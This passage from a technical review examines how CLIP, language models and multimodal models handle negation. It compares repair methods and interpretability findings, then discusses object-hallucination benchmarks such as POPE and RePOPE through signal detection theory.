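To test the method, they wrote SimpleNeg, a set of 900 short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". Each version of CLIP searched 25,000 COCO images for each query. A multimodal judge then applied the same two checks to the top image as in their NegBench rescoring. The table shows how often the top image passed both checks, for judges of three sizes (in billions of parameters).

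| Version of CLIP | 32B judge | 8B judge | 4B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 44.9% | 46.0% | 46.9% |
| CoN-CLIP | 30.7% | 31.7% | 30.9% |
| NegCLIP | 46.0% | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on 12 million negation examples | 53.1% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Steered CLIP | 54.3% | 53.7% | 54.0% |

Steering clearly beats plain CLIP with all three judges, and it needed only 4,000 captions and no images. It looks about equal to large-scale fine-tuning. With the largest judge, steering leads by 1.2 points, about 11 of the 900 queries, and with either of the smaller judges it comes second. Averaged over the first five results, it leads with every judge, but by only 0.9 points with the 8B judge.

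The judge is a multimodal model that answers yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, and such models make errors, including a bias towards answering yes. If the judge misses a cashier at the back of the shop, a failed search counts as a success. These errors may not affect all methods equally. An object that the judge misses may also be one that CLIP's image encoder barely encodes, and a method that ranks pictures with clearly visible cashiers lower would tend to bring up pictures with barely visible ones.

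How steering works is also unclear, because it adds the same direction, *w*, whether the query is about cashiers or dogs. If Sammani and colleagues had added *w* only to the final text vector, it would have favoured the same images for every query. To exclude cashiers from one search and dogs from another, the later layers have to combine the stronger negation signal with their representation of the negated object. The gains suggest that they do this to some extent, but the SimpleNeg results don't show whether steering improved negation specifically or search in general. On the ten queries about unusual scenes, steered CLIP put a valid image first for only two more queries than plain CLIP did, eight compared with six.

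### Scoring without a single text vector

Kang and colleagues conclude from their proof that any repair must stop representing each text and image as a single unit vector. Their own method keeps CLIP's encoders frozen but uses the vectors for every text token and image patch, most of which CLIP normally discards. It computes the cosine between each token and each patch, producing a grid of 30 rows by 197 columns called a dense cosine similarity map (DCSM). Words such as "no" and "left of" have no visible counterpart, so their rows contain little useful information. The method replaces each of these rows with a fixed random pattern specific to that word. A small convolutional network, which detects local patterns in the grid, then turns the map into a score. In principle, it can learn that when the pattern for "no" is next to the row for "dog", a strong match in the "dog" row should lower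 the score.

Kang and colleagues trained the network, which has two convolutional layers, on roughly 20,000 examples. They built the negation examples from pairs of images with different objects, using captions that affirm an object from one image and deny an object from the other. With training pictures from COCO, accuracy on NegBench's four-way questions rose from 41.5% to 48.6% on COCO and from 37.9% to 49.0% on VOC2007. With synthetic training pictures, accuracy was slightly below plain CLIP's on both (38.8% and 35.2%). The gain on negation therefore depends on the training data as well as on the richer representation. On spatial questions, however, both versions did far better than CLIP.

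DCSM also loses much of CLIP's efficiency. A search engine using CLIP can store one vector per image and compare it with a query in a single multiplication. With DCSM, it has to store 197 vectors per image and run the network on every pair of query and image. Ordinary classification is also less accurate. On a set of flower photographs, accuracy fell from 67.7% to 43.7% with the COCO-trained version.

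### Subtracting what the query denies

CLIPGlasses, the separate module from *Not Just What's There*, leaves the encoders alone and corrects the score. One part, the Lens, takes a text such as "a lawn with no dog" and produces a vector for the denied object, "dog". It draws on the first three layers of the text encoder, which carry more of the grammar, and on the final output. Another part, the Frame, looks at the text and the image and sets a weight λ between 0 and 1. The score becomes

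score = similarity(image, text) − λ · max[similarity(image, denied object), 0]

A small classifier turns the subtraction on only when the text contains a negation. Suppose a photograph of a dog on a lawn scores 0.28 with "a lawn with no dog" and 0.27 with "dog", while a photograph of an empty lawn scores 0.25 and 0.15. Plain CLIP uses only the first score, so the photograph with the dog ranks higher. Subtracting the "dog" score multiplied by λ = 0.6 gives 0.12 for the photograph with the dog and 0.16 for the empty lawn, so the empty lawn ranks higher.

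As intended, the weight was highest for "no" and fell progressively for "not any", "appears to be absent" and "may not be". The Lens also learns to output the denied object, which is some evidence that the text encoder's layers contain information about what the caption negates. The 99% probe could not show this.

The accuracy figures are less convincing. CLIPGlasses reached 96.6% on CoN-CLIP's own test, but a system can pass that test without using the image. On the four-way COCO questions, it scored 34.5% and CoN-CLIP scored 25.7% after both had trained on the same captions. The comparison leaves out plain CLIP, which scored 39.2% and 41.5% in the two sizes that Kang and colleagues tested. CLIPGlasses therefore seems to outperform the fine-tuned CoN-CLIP but not the plain CLIP it started from. It does preserve CLIP's other abilities, since its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image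 classification, fell only from 53.9% to 53.3%.

Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, subtract the denied object in a simpler way, starting from the idea that "not a cat" describes a region of the space and not a point. A language model splits a query such as "a dog but not a cat" into "a dog" and "a cat", and CLIP encodes the two separately, so the encoder never processes the word "not". Around each of the resulting vectors, *a* for the wanted object and *n* for the unwanted one, they draw a cap containing all directions within an angle ρ. The region for the query is the part of the cap around *a* that lies outside the cap around *n*. An image's score is its cosine with the central direction of that region:

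*d* = [sin(ρ + θ/2) *a* − sin(ρ − θ/2) *n*] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between *a* and *n*. (The equation in the paper has a plus sign in the middle, but its pseudocode has the minus sign that the geometry requires.) Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues set ρ through a cosine threshold, which works best between 0.90 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.90, ρ is 25.8°. If *a* and *n* have a cosine of 0.8, they are 36.9° apart and *d* is about 1.16*a* − 0.21*n*. This moves the query vector 7.4° from "a dog", directly away from "a cat".

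This small shift raised CLIP's accuracy on the four-way COCO questions from 39.2% to 66.3%, and on the questions whose correct answer is purely negative from 6.6% to 71.8%. Recall@5 for negated searches on COCO rose from 47.9% to 55.1%, about the same as the 54.8% for ordinary searches. BioMedCLIP's accuracy on the lung-opacity task rose from 45.5% to 67.4%. SpaceVLM scored 68.1% on COCO, 19.5 points higher than DCSM with the same size of CLIP.

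The method does not train CLIP, but Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues used small subsets of NegBench's COCO and VOC2007 data to fine-tune the language model that splits the queries. They also chose the threshold separately for each dataset. Some of the gain may come from fitting the language model to the benchmark's phrasing of negation.

### Whether the proof and the repairs conflict

SpaceVLM reduces its region to one vector and compares that vector with each image by an ordinary dot product. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues nevertheless offer their own proof that a single vector cannot model negation. They argue that no vector can separate images of cats from all other images by a positive margin. Their calculation shows only that a vector can't have a clearly positive cosine with many unrelated images at once. Given 100 images at right angles to one another, for example, at least one has a cosine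 of 0.1 or less with any vector. But separation doesn't require positive cosines. The vector opposite "cat" separates the two groups by a margin because it gives pictures of cats a negative score and unrelated pictures a score of about zero.

This argument is partly sound, because even an ideal vector for "not a cat" must have a low cosine with many of the images it correctly describes. This causes problems when a system applies a fixed cut-off to all queries, since a cut-off suited to "a cat" would reject nearly every image that fits "not a cat". It does no harm when a system ranks images for one query.

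DCSM is compatible with Kang and colleagues' proof because it doesn't use single vectors. CLIPGlasses comes close to using them. If λ were the same for every image, subtracting the two similarities would usually be equivalent to scoring with one vector, the text vector minus λ times the denied object's vector. SpaceVLM uses one vector per query and has by far the best results of the three on NegBench. It contradicts the conclusion that every repair must abandon unit vectors, but not the proof's calculation, which relies on an overlap condition that a search engine doesn't need.

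SpaceVLM's negations can even satisfy the overlap condition. For a query that only denies something, Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues use the neutral text "This is a photo" as the wanted part. This places "not a dog" and "not a cat" close to that text and therefore close to each other, much like the tilted negations above. In these experiments, the text encoder's handling of "not" was more of an obstacle than the shared space. SpaceVLM uses a language model to handle "not" instead. Brody had similarly suggested using CLIP to recognise the basic categories and combining the results outside it.

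## How language models compute "not"

Leaving "not" to a language model, as SpaceVLM does, only helps if language models handle the word well, and early models didn't. BERT, an influential model from 2018, learned by filling in words blanked out of sentences. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) had it complete "Birds can" and "Birds cannot". Its first choice was "fly" for both, with a slightly higher probability after "cannot". On their largest group of prompts, covering about 20,000 facts, the bigger version of BERT gave a statement and its negation the same top answer 45% of the time. One version of ELMo, an older model, did so 89% of the time.

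BERT seems to have struggled with "not" more because it lacked feedback about which sentences were false than because it saw too few negated sentences. Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences were too rare in the training text, but rarity explains more about image captions than about prose. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, cite estimates that about 9% of sentences in Wikipedia and over 28% in books contain negation. Kassner and Schütze also trained BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus. Even with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, it got only 20% of new sentences of either kind right, compared with about 90% of those it had seen. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it got 100% of new sentences right.

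*This is not a Dataset* (2023), a benchmark of about 400,000 sentences, showed that language models newer than BERT still relied on superficial cues when a sentence contained a negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) reports that another 2023 study found larger models could be even less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and that only training models to follow instructions reduced the problem.

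### Current models

Today's best models can score perfectly on one test of negation and poorly on another. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) wrote logic puzzles from rules of the form "x is true if y is not true" and told the model what "not" should mean. Under one meaning, a statement is false if every attempt to prove it fails, while under another it can also be undefined. The choice matters when rules are circular, for example when b holds if c doesn't, c holds if d doesn't, and d holds if b doesn't. No assignment of true and false satisfies all three rules. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every puzzle correctly. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the meaning of "not".

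In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that look much easier. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", which any other city would answer correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer on about 40% of the questions it had first answered correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 52%, and six open models on between 37% and 71%.

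Some of these repeats may be answers to the question the user probably meant to ask. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model could reasonably treat "not" as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but not that they were natural. They also found that the more confident a model had been in an answer, the more often it repeated it. This suggests that the association between "capital of Spain" and "Madrid" works against the negation, and overrides it when the association is strong. The logic puzzles use arbitrary rules, so they have no familiar answer that could override the negation.

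The wording of a negation also affects accuracy. Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably", and compared questions beginning "Is it incorrect that" with ones beginning "Is it not correct that". Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points, although the two forms mean the same. Hasan and colleagues note that the second form can sound like a request for agreement, so part of the gap may reflect how models interpret the speaker. Reasoning before answering seems to help. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models had to describe a word without using forbidden words, as in the game Taboo. The open model gpt-oss-20b complied 92.3% of the time with reasoning on and 82.5% with it off.

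### Right direction, wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues tested two hypotheses about how "not" is computed inside a model, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model can't find the answer by adding up what each word suggests, because "amphibian" suggests "frog" and "not" suggests nothing in particular. Under the suppression hypothesis, the model promotes words for animals in general and demotes those for amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it builds a vector for "not an amphibian" that favours, for example, mammals, and combines this vector with "animal".

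They wrote 81 questions by hand, used GPT-4 to bring the total to 162, and put each into four templates. This gave 648 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the positive prompt *P*₊ ("An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a") has the answer *y*₊ ("frog"), and the negated prompt *P*₋ has the answer *y*₋ ("dog"). Let Δ(*P*; *a*, *b*) be the logit of *a* minus the logit of *b* after prompt *P*. Then

Positive accuracy = share of pairs with Δ(*P*₊; *y*₊, *y*₋) > 0

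Negated accuracy = share of pairs with Δ(*P*₋; *y*₋, *y*₊) > 0

Sensitivity = share of pairs with Δ(*P*₋; *y*₋, *y*₊) > Δ(*P*₊; *y*₋, *y*₊)

A pair counts towards this sensitivity, which is different from d′, if the negation moves the model towards the right answer by any amount. Suppose "frog" leads "dog" by 6 logits after the positive prompt and by 1 after the negated prompt. The negation has cut the odds in favour of "frog" from about 400 to 1 to less than 3 to 1, so the pair counts towards sensitivity. But "frog" is still ahead, so the pair lowers negated accuracy.

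The table shows results for six open models with roughly 7 billion parameters, none trained to follow instructions. The last two columns are from an experiment, described below, in which Zhou and colleagues disabled attention from a certain layer onwards.

| Model | Positive accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy, late attention off | Off from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
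| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

Negated accuracy is close to the 50% that guessing would give, even though the negation almost always shifts the models in the right direction. In about half the pairs, the shift is too small. Negated accuracy was still only 53% to 64% when Zhou and colleagues averaged over several right and wrong answers per prompt, so an odd choice of answer words doesn't explain the low accuracy.

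The sensitivity figures probably overstate how well the models process negation. In the example pair, "indeed" replaces "not", and "indeed an amphibian" may itself make "frog" a more likely answer. Some of the shift could therefore come from removing "indeed". Zhou and colleagues showed that the average shift was larger than for randomly chosen answer words, which rules out chance but not an effect of "indeed". A third version of each prompt with neither word would help separate the effect of "not" from that of "indeed".

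### Attention heads that promote the associated word

Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers to "shortcut heads", attention heads in the later layers that raise the logit of "frog" because it goes with "amphibian", whether or not the prompt contains "not". To test this, they disabled attention from a given layer to the end by letting each token attend only to itself and to the first token of the prompt, which carries no useful information. They left the feed-forward parts working. This is a fairly mild intervention, since the last token normally gives these two positions 64% to 80% of its attention.

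Negated accuracy rose in all six models, to between 64% and 69%. Positive accuracy was almost back to normal by the layer where the intervention worked best, so the improvement doesn't come from just damaging the model's knowledge of frogs. In checkpoints from OLMo 2's training, negated accuracy first fell sharply, then recovered and levelled off, which suggests that the shortcut forms early.

However, Zhou and colleagues tried starting at every layer and reported each model's best result, choosing the layer on the same prompts they used to measure the gain. The best of some 30 noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck, so 64% to 69% is an overestimate of what the method would achieve on new prompts. With 162 distinct questions, sampling error alone is roughly 2 to 4 points, and neighbouring layers give similar scores, which limits how much luck could have added. The gains of 15 to 21 points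 for Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo are too large to be mostly luck, but the gains of about 8 points for the two Qwen models are less certain. Choosing the layer on half of the questions and testing it on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

Even at the best layer, about a third of the answers remain wrong, so late attention can't be the only cause. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found a similar conflict with a different main cause. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B questions with one obvious answer and told it not to use that word. When the word had a probability below 20% without the ban, the model used it anyway in 5% of samples. When the probability was 80% or more, it did so in 44%. Among these high-probability words, the ban cut the average probability from 93% to 22% where it worked, but only from 94% to 86% where it failed. The two groups separated late, in the last six of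 28 layers, as in the shortcut account. In those layers, however, most of the push towards the forbidden word came from the feed-forward parts, while attention pushed weakly against it.

### From "not" to "dog"

Zhou and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B get from "not an amphibian" to "dog" when they succeed. Most of the details below are for Llama.

Attention first carries information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations there to tell negated prompts from positive ones, and by layer 4 it was almost always right on prompts it hadn't been trained on. As with the similar probe of CLIP's text encoder, this result doesn't show that the model has combined "not" with "amphibian".

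Yoon and colleagues provide causal evidence for an indirect route of this kind in Gemma 3 12B. They replaced the information that attention carried between particular groups of words with the information it carried in the question without "not". Replacing the direct path from "not" to the end of the prompt moved the model's preference only 1.3% of the way back to the original answer. The shift was 15.1% for the path from "not" to words such as "the capital of", and 21.9% for the path from those words to the end.

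In Llama, attention around layer 14 then carries the result to the end of the prompt. Disabling attention in a few layers there sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts. A second method, which swapped in attention outputs from the positive prompt, identified the same layers. Disabling attention around layer 17 instead raised accuracy, which places the shortcut heads just after the layers that carry the result.

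Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the middle layers' attention outputs to see which words they promote and demote. For "not gas" the top promoted words included "solid", for "not in Asia" they included "America", and for "not located near the ocean" they included "inland". The researchers then had a language model check the ten most promoted words in each of nine layers. For more than 80% of prompts, it found at least one word related to the negated phrase. For more than 30%, it found at least one word related to the original concept among the most demoted words, such as "european" for "not in Europe". Both kinds of evidence peaked at layer 14.

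Later feed-forward layers, roughly 17 to 25, turn this into an answer, though the evidence for this step is thinner. Zhou and colleagues identified the layers that did most to raise the right answer over the wrong one. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of learned features, and inspected about 50 features for each of some 20 prompts. For "operating systems that are not open source", one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". They found such features for only 8 of the prompts, 13 in all.

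### Construction or suppression

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both construction and suppression, but mainly construction, because they found evidence of construction for over 80% of prompts and of suppression for just over 30%. These figures are hard to compare. Many more words count as "not in Asia" than as "in Asia", so a match is easier to find among the promoted words. One match among 90 words is enough, and the checking model is told to accept "Remaining" as evidence of "not biodegradable". Zhou and colleagues don't report how often such matches occur for positive prompts, which would show how many to expect by chance. The logit lens may also be worse at revealing suppression. When Zhou and colleagues inspected individual features, they found the most demoted words mostly uninterpretable. They take this as a further sign that construction is stronger, but it could equally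 be a limit of the method. The examples are good evidence that construction happens, but the evidence that it is the main mechanism is much weaker.

Yoon and colleagues give suppression a larger role. In Gemma 3 12B, some heads normally retrieve "Madrid" by attending to "Spain", but they attend to it less under negation. Other heads promote cities in general, and certain neurons promote a particular city such as Paris. The alternatives promoted stay much the same whatever the original answer was. When a model's most strongly promoted alternative happened to be the original answer, the model was usually more likely to repeat that answer. This is evidence against the model building a vector for "a city other than Madrid", because the cities such a vector promotes should depend on which city is excluded.

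The two accounts may both be right about their own prompts. A vector for "not a gas" can have clear content because the phrase leaves solids and liquids. But "not the capital of Spain" leaves nearly every city in the world, so a model can construct little beyond "some other city".

Suppressing a concept also doesn't erase it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compared concepts that a prompt mentioned, told the model to avoid, or left out. Concepts to avoid were harder to read from the model's activations than mentioned ones, but far easier than those left out. Detecting "amphibian" in the activations with a probe therefore doesn't show whether the prompt affirmed or denied it.

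In the failures that Yoon and colleagues examined, the suppression was present but weak. One head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, and from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated its answer. This resembles the gap between sensitivity and accuracy, and it suggests a remedy: exaggerate the shift that the model already makes. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B towards the logits

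target = logits(original) + *β* [logits(negated) − logits(original)]

where *β* is at least 1 and just large enough for another answer to lead by a set margin. The margin is larger when the model was more confident in its original answer. In the earlier example, the negation cut the lead of "frog" from 6 to 1, a shift of 5. With *β* = 1.5 the shift becomes 7.5, and "dog" leads by 1.5.

After training on one of the six benchmarks, the model changed its answer in 96.6% of cases on that benchmark, up from 58.1%, and in 85.0% of cases on the other five, up from 46.9%. Its average score on general tests barely changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers made the model change its answer about as often, but within each category of the training benchmark it gave the same alternative about 92% of the time. Similarly, CoN-CLIP's representations of negated sentences collapsed towards a single point.

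### Whether there is a negation circuit

A tempting next step is to look for one small group of attention heads that handles negation. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, report such a group in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. They measured how much a negation changes the probability of a target word *t*:

score = ln *P*(*t* | affirmative text) − ln *P*(*t* | negated text)

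They selected heads using sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", and then switched those heads off. On other sentences of this type, the average score rose for all five forms of negation they tried. On xNot360, a set of 360 more varied sentence pairs, switching off the same heads lowered the score slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755.

It is unclear which of these changes is an improvement. Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive score as a failure. But if *t* is the word that makes the affirmative sentence true, a model that processes "not" correctly should give *t* a lower probability in the negated sentence, which makes the score positive. Their interpretation also changes between datasets. By their definition, the drop on xNot360 is an improvement, yet they suggest that switching off the heads slightly harmed the model there. The drop is only 0.007, so it may not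 mean much.

The opposite effects are still a reason to be cautious about calling these heads a "circuit". Heads that carry information about jumping, or a general preference for affirmative statements, can affect the answer to a negated sentence without computing negation. To call them a negation circuit, researchers would need to show that removing them weakens the effect of "not" across different kinds of text, and the GPT-2 results don't show this.

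Findings also differ between models. Yoon and colleagues averaged the change that negation makes to the activation at the end of the prompt, then subtracted this average from the activations for negated questions that the model had answered appropriately. Gemma 3 12B returned to its original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% without the subtraction. For Qwen3.5 9B the figure rose only from 1.1% to 11.6%, and for Llama 3.1 8B it stayed at about 20%. In *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), early layers suppressed forbidden words and a few heads in the middle layers amplified them, whereas in Llama the middle layers contribute most to handling negation correctly. These results fit better with several mechanisms that push the output in different directions, with a balance that depends on the model and the prompt, than with a single circuit.

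All of this evidence comes from fairly small open models. Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, so they can't check whether those models' repeated answers have the same cause. Zhou and colleagues' prompts are also short, put an explicit "not", "no" or "cannot" close to the concept, and stop where the answer belongs. They leave out words such as "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody".

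Words with a built-in negation, such as "uncomfortable" and "unable", may behave differently from separate words such as "not". Tan and Blanco gave models extra training in predicting whether the next sentence would contain a negation. For the larger BERT model, training with built-in negations raised accuracy on a reading test about negation from 46.8% to 50.1%, while training with separate words raised it only to 48.3%.

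## Yes-or-no questions about objects and the bias towards yes

A model that handles the word "not" correctly can still wrongly answer "Is there a guard on this machine?", because the question contains no negation. Researchers have mostly studied such errors on photographs of everyday scenes. They began with cases where models wrongly answered yes, because early multimodal models said yes to almost anything.

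### Counting objects in captions and asking about them

CHAIR, a measure from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), compares the objects that a caption mentions with the objects that people recorded for the same image. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with an invented object / all captions

Neither fraction includes the objects that a caption leaves out. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a ball and a bench, but no tree. The caption "a dog" gets a perfect score of 0, while "a dog with a ball on a bench under a tree" gets a CHAIRᵢ of 1/4. A model can improve its score by mentioning fewer objects. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) guards against this by also reporting recall, the share of the recorded objects that the caption mentions.

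Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that CHAIR scores also depend on the wording of the request. LLaVA invented objects in 32.7% of its captions when they asked for "a short caption" and in 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description". The captions from the second prompt were about 40% longer.

They proposed asking about one object at a time instead, with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their benchmark, POPE, usually consists of 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. Its three versions differ only in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version picks them at random, the popular version uses the most common objects in the collection that are missing from the photograph, and the adversarial version uses the missing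 objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph. For a picture of a person on a chair at a dining table, an absent object might be an airplane in the random version, a car in the popular version and a couch in the adversarial version.

Half of the correct answers are "yes", but in the random version LLaVA answered "yes" 95% of the time and was 54% accurate. Another model, mPLUG-Owl, answered "yes" 96% of the time and was 53% accurate. When early models invented objects in captions, between 42% and 55% of those objects, depending on the model, were among the ten most common of COCO's 80 object types.

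### Sensitivity and criterion

A model that nearly always answers "yes" may be unable to tell present objects from absent ones, or it may tell them apart fairly well but say "yes" on very little evidence. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies, following one bell curve when the object is present and another when it is absent. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their spread, and the criterion is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

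Let *H* be the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes", and *F* the share of absent objects for which it does. If the two curves have the same spread, then

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the model can't tell present objects from absent ones at all. A negative c means a bias towards "yes".

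The two made-up models below separate present from absent objects equally well, but have different criteria.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" when the object is present (*H*) | 95% | 75% |
| "Yes" when the object is absent (*F*) | 40% | 11% |
| False negations | 5% | 25% |
| False affirmations | 40% | 11% |
| d′ | 1.645 + 0.253 = 1.90 | 0.674 + 1.227 = 1.90 |
| c | −0.70 | 0.28 |
| Accuracy if half the objects are present | 77.5% | 82% |

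Model A makes eight times as many false affirmations as false negations, while model B makes more than twice as many false negations as false affirmations. Accuracy does not show this difference, and it also changes with the share of objects that are present. If 59% are present, both models score 81%. If 80% are present, A scores 88% and B 78%, and if 20% are present, A scores 67% and B 86%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) raises the same problem for a model that judges from images whether damaged buildings are unsafe. On a benchmark with many unsafe buildings, the model can become more accurate by answering "unsafe" more readily, even if it gets no better at distinguishing safe buildings from unsafe ones.

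LLaVA's early accuracy of 54% was close to chance, and most of the problem seems to have been its bias towards yes. The figures from Li and colleagues imply that it answered yes for 99.8% of present objects and about 91% of absent ones. The formulas then give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about −2.1. With the same d′ and no bias, LLaVA would have scored 78%. This estimate is rough because it depends on three misses in 1,500 questions.

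A model's criterion can change with the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested language models on judgements about texts and varied details that should affect only the lean towards one answer, such as the order of the answer options. Changing the order moved the criterion, c, by 0.78 on average and sensitivity, d′, by only 0.16. A shift of 0.78 towards "no" would take model A from 40% false affirmations and 5% false negations to about 15% and 19%. If multimodal models react similarly, a criterion measured with one prompt describes the model only under that prompt.

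### Label errors in POPE

POPE takes its answers from COCO's object labels, and many of these are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all 500 photographs. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, the original annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Questions labelled "no" were more reliable, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. Most of these errors involved objects that are easy to overlook, such as chairs behind a tennis player.

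Neuhaus and Hein published the counts for 17 real models, including a pair much like A and B. The table shows averages over the three versions of POPE, with d′ and c calculated from the error rates.

| Model | Labels | Accuracy | False affirmations | False negations | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | Original | 89.5% | 14.4% | 6.5% | 2.6 | −0.23 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | Original | 88.5% | 2.7% | 20.3% | 2.8 | 0.55 |
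| InternVL2.5-26B | Corrected | 91.6% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 3.4 | −0.62 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | Corrected | 94.1% | 2.9% | 9.9% | 3.2 | 0.31 |

With the original labels, the two models differ by one point in accuracy, but one makes five times as many false affirmations and the other three times as many false negations. Correcting the labels halves PaliGemma2's false negation rate and cuts InternVL2.5's by more than four fifths. In most cases where InternVL2.5 had seemed to deny a visible object, either the object was absent and the label was wrong, or the question was ambiguous. The average rate of false affirmations barely changes, although the number of false affirmations nearly doubles for most models in the random version.

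POPE is no longer useful for comparing good models. *SpecLook* (November 2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single view of the image and passes others on for a closer look. On POPE, 234 of its single-view answers were marked wrong, but under the corrected labels 137 of these are right and 41 are excluded as ambiguous. With those labels, 98.0% of the single-view answers are right, though the questions answered this way are probably easier than average because the system passed the others on.

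High scores on POPE don't carry over to DASH, a benchmark that asks the same kind of question about images chosen because they lead models to say a missing object is present. In *FINER*, a 2026 CVPR paper, Xiao, Kim and colleagues report that InternVL-3.5-14B, a 2025 model, scored 91.8% on POPE with corrected labels and 55.8% on DASH.

### One false detail in a true description

Xiao and colleagues looked for wrong "yes" answers to longer questions. In the first experiment, they began by asking about an object that the image lacked, such as a wolf in a picture of a cat. They then made the question longer in seven steps, each time keeping the description true except for one detail, so the correct answer was always "no". By the last step, the question described the cat's coat, head, ears and position on a chair correctly, and got only the colour of the chair wrong. On one set of 320 images,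 InternVL-3.5-14B was right about 80% of the time at the first step but only about 20% at the last three. On a second set of 1,687, its accuracy fell from about 58% to about 15%.

The model may have failed to check the last detail, or it may have leaned towards "yes" because most of the description fitted. This experiment can't distinguish between the two because the correct answer to every question was "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%.

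The main benchmark pairs each false question with a true one. For a picture with a cat and a door frame, the false question is "Can you see cat and pillar in this image?" The model chooses between "Yes, I can see cat and pillar" and four answers of the form "No, but I can see cat and…", only one of which names the door frame. It gets credit only if it also answers the true question correctly, so guessing gives 4%. These are the results on the set built from COCO images:

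| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.2% | 62.5% | 30.1% | 28.9% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 74.5% | 68.1% | 47.0% | 21.8% |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 77.8% | 78.1% | 66.8% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.7% | 77.3% | 77.8% | 58.2% |

The last column has questions with a false premise, such as "What is looking out of the door with a light gray color?" when the door is dark green. The right answer corrects the colour, but all four models often accepted the premise or chose another wrong answer. A model that rejects the pillar but chooses "fence" over "door frame" also loses the point, so some failures in the table aren't false affirmations. Language models wrote the false details, and people checked only samples of them. All four models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

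### Actions that don't happen

*Learning to Deny* (Abdullah, Azad and Rawat, 2026) tested the same weakness on video. Its benchmark, UCF101-AD, has 11,283 clips based on the actions in an older collection, UCF101. In most clips the setting suggests an action that never takes place. For example, someone holds a marker in front of a board without writing, or players dribble and pass on a basketball court but nobody dunks. People selected and checked all the clips. The models had to choose the best description from eleven options, including the suggested action and "None".

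Most models chose the action more than 90% of the time when it took place, but when it didn't, most chose "None" only 20% to 35% of the time. VideoLLaMA3-7B did best in the second case, at 51.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 97.6% on actions that took place and 45.7% on those that didn't, while GPT-4o mini scored 90.1% and 21.5%. Reasoning before answering raised Ovis2.5-9B's score from 34.1% to 40.4%, but the reasoning version of Kimi-VL scored 20.9%, lower than the ordinary version's 29.6%.

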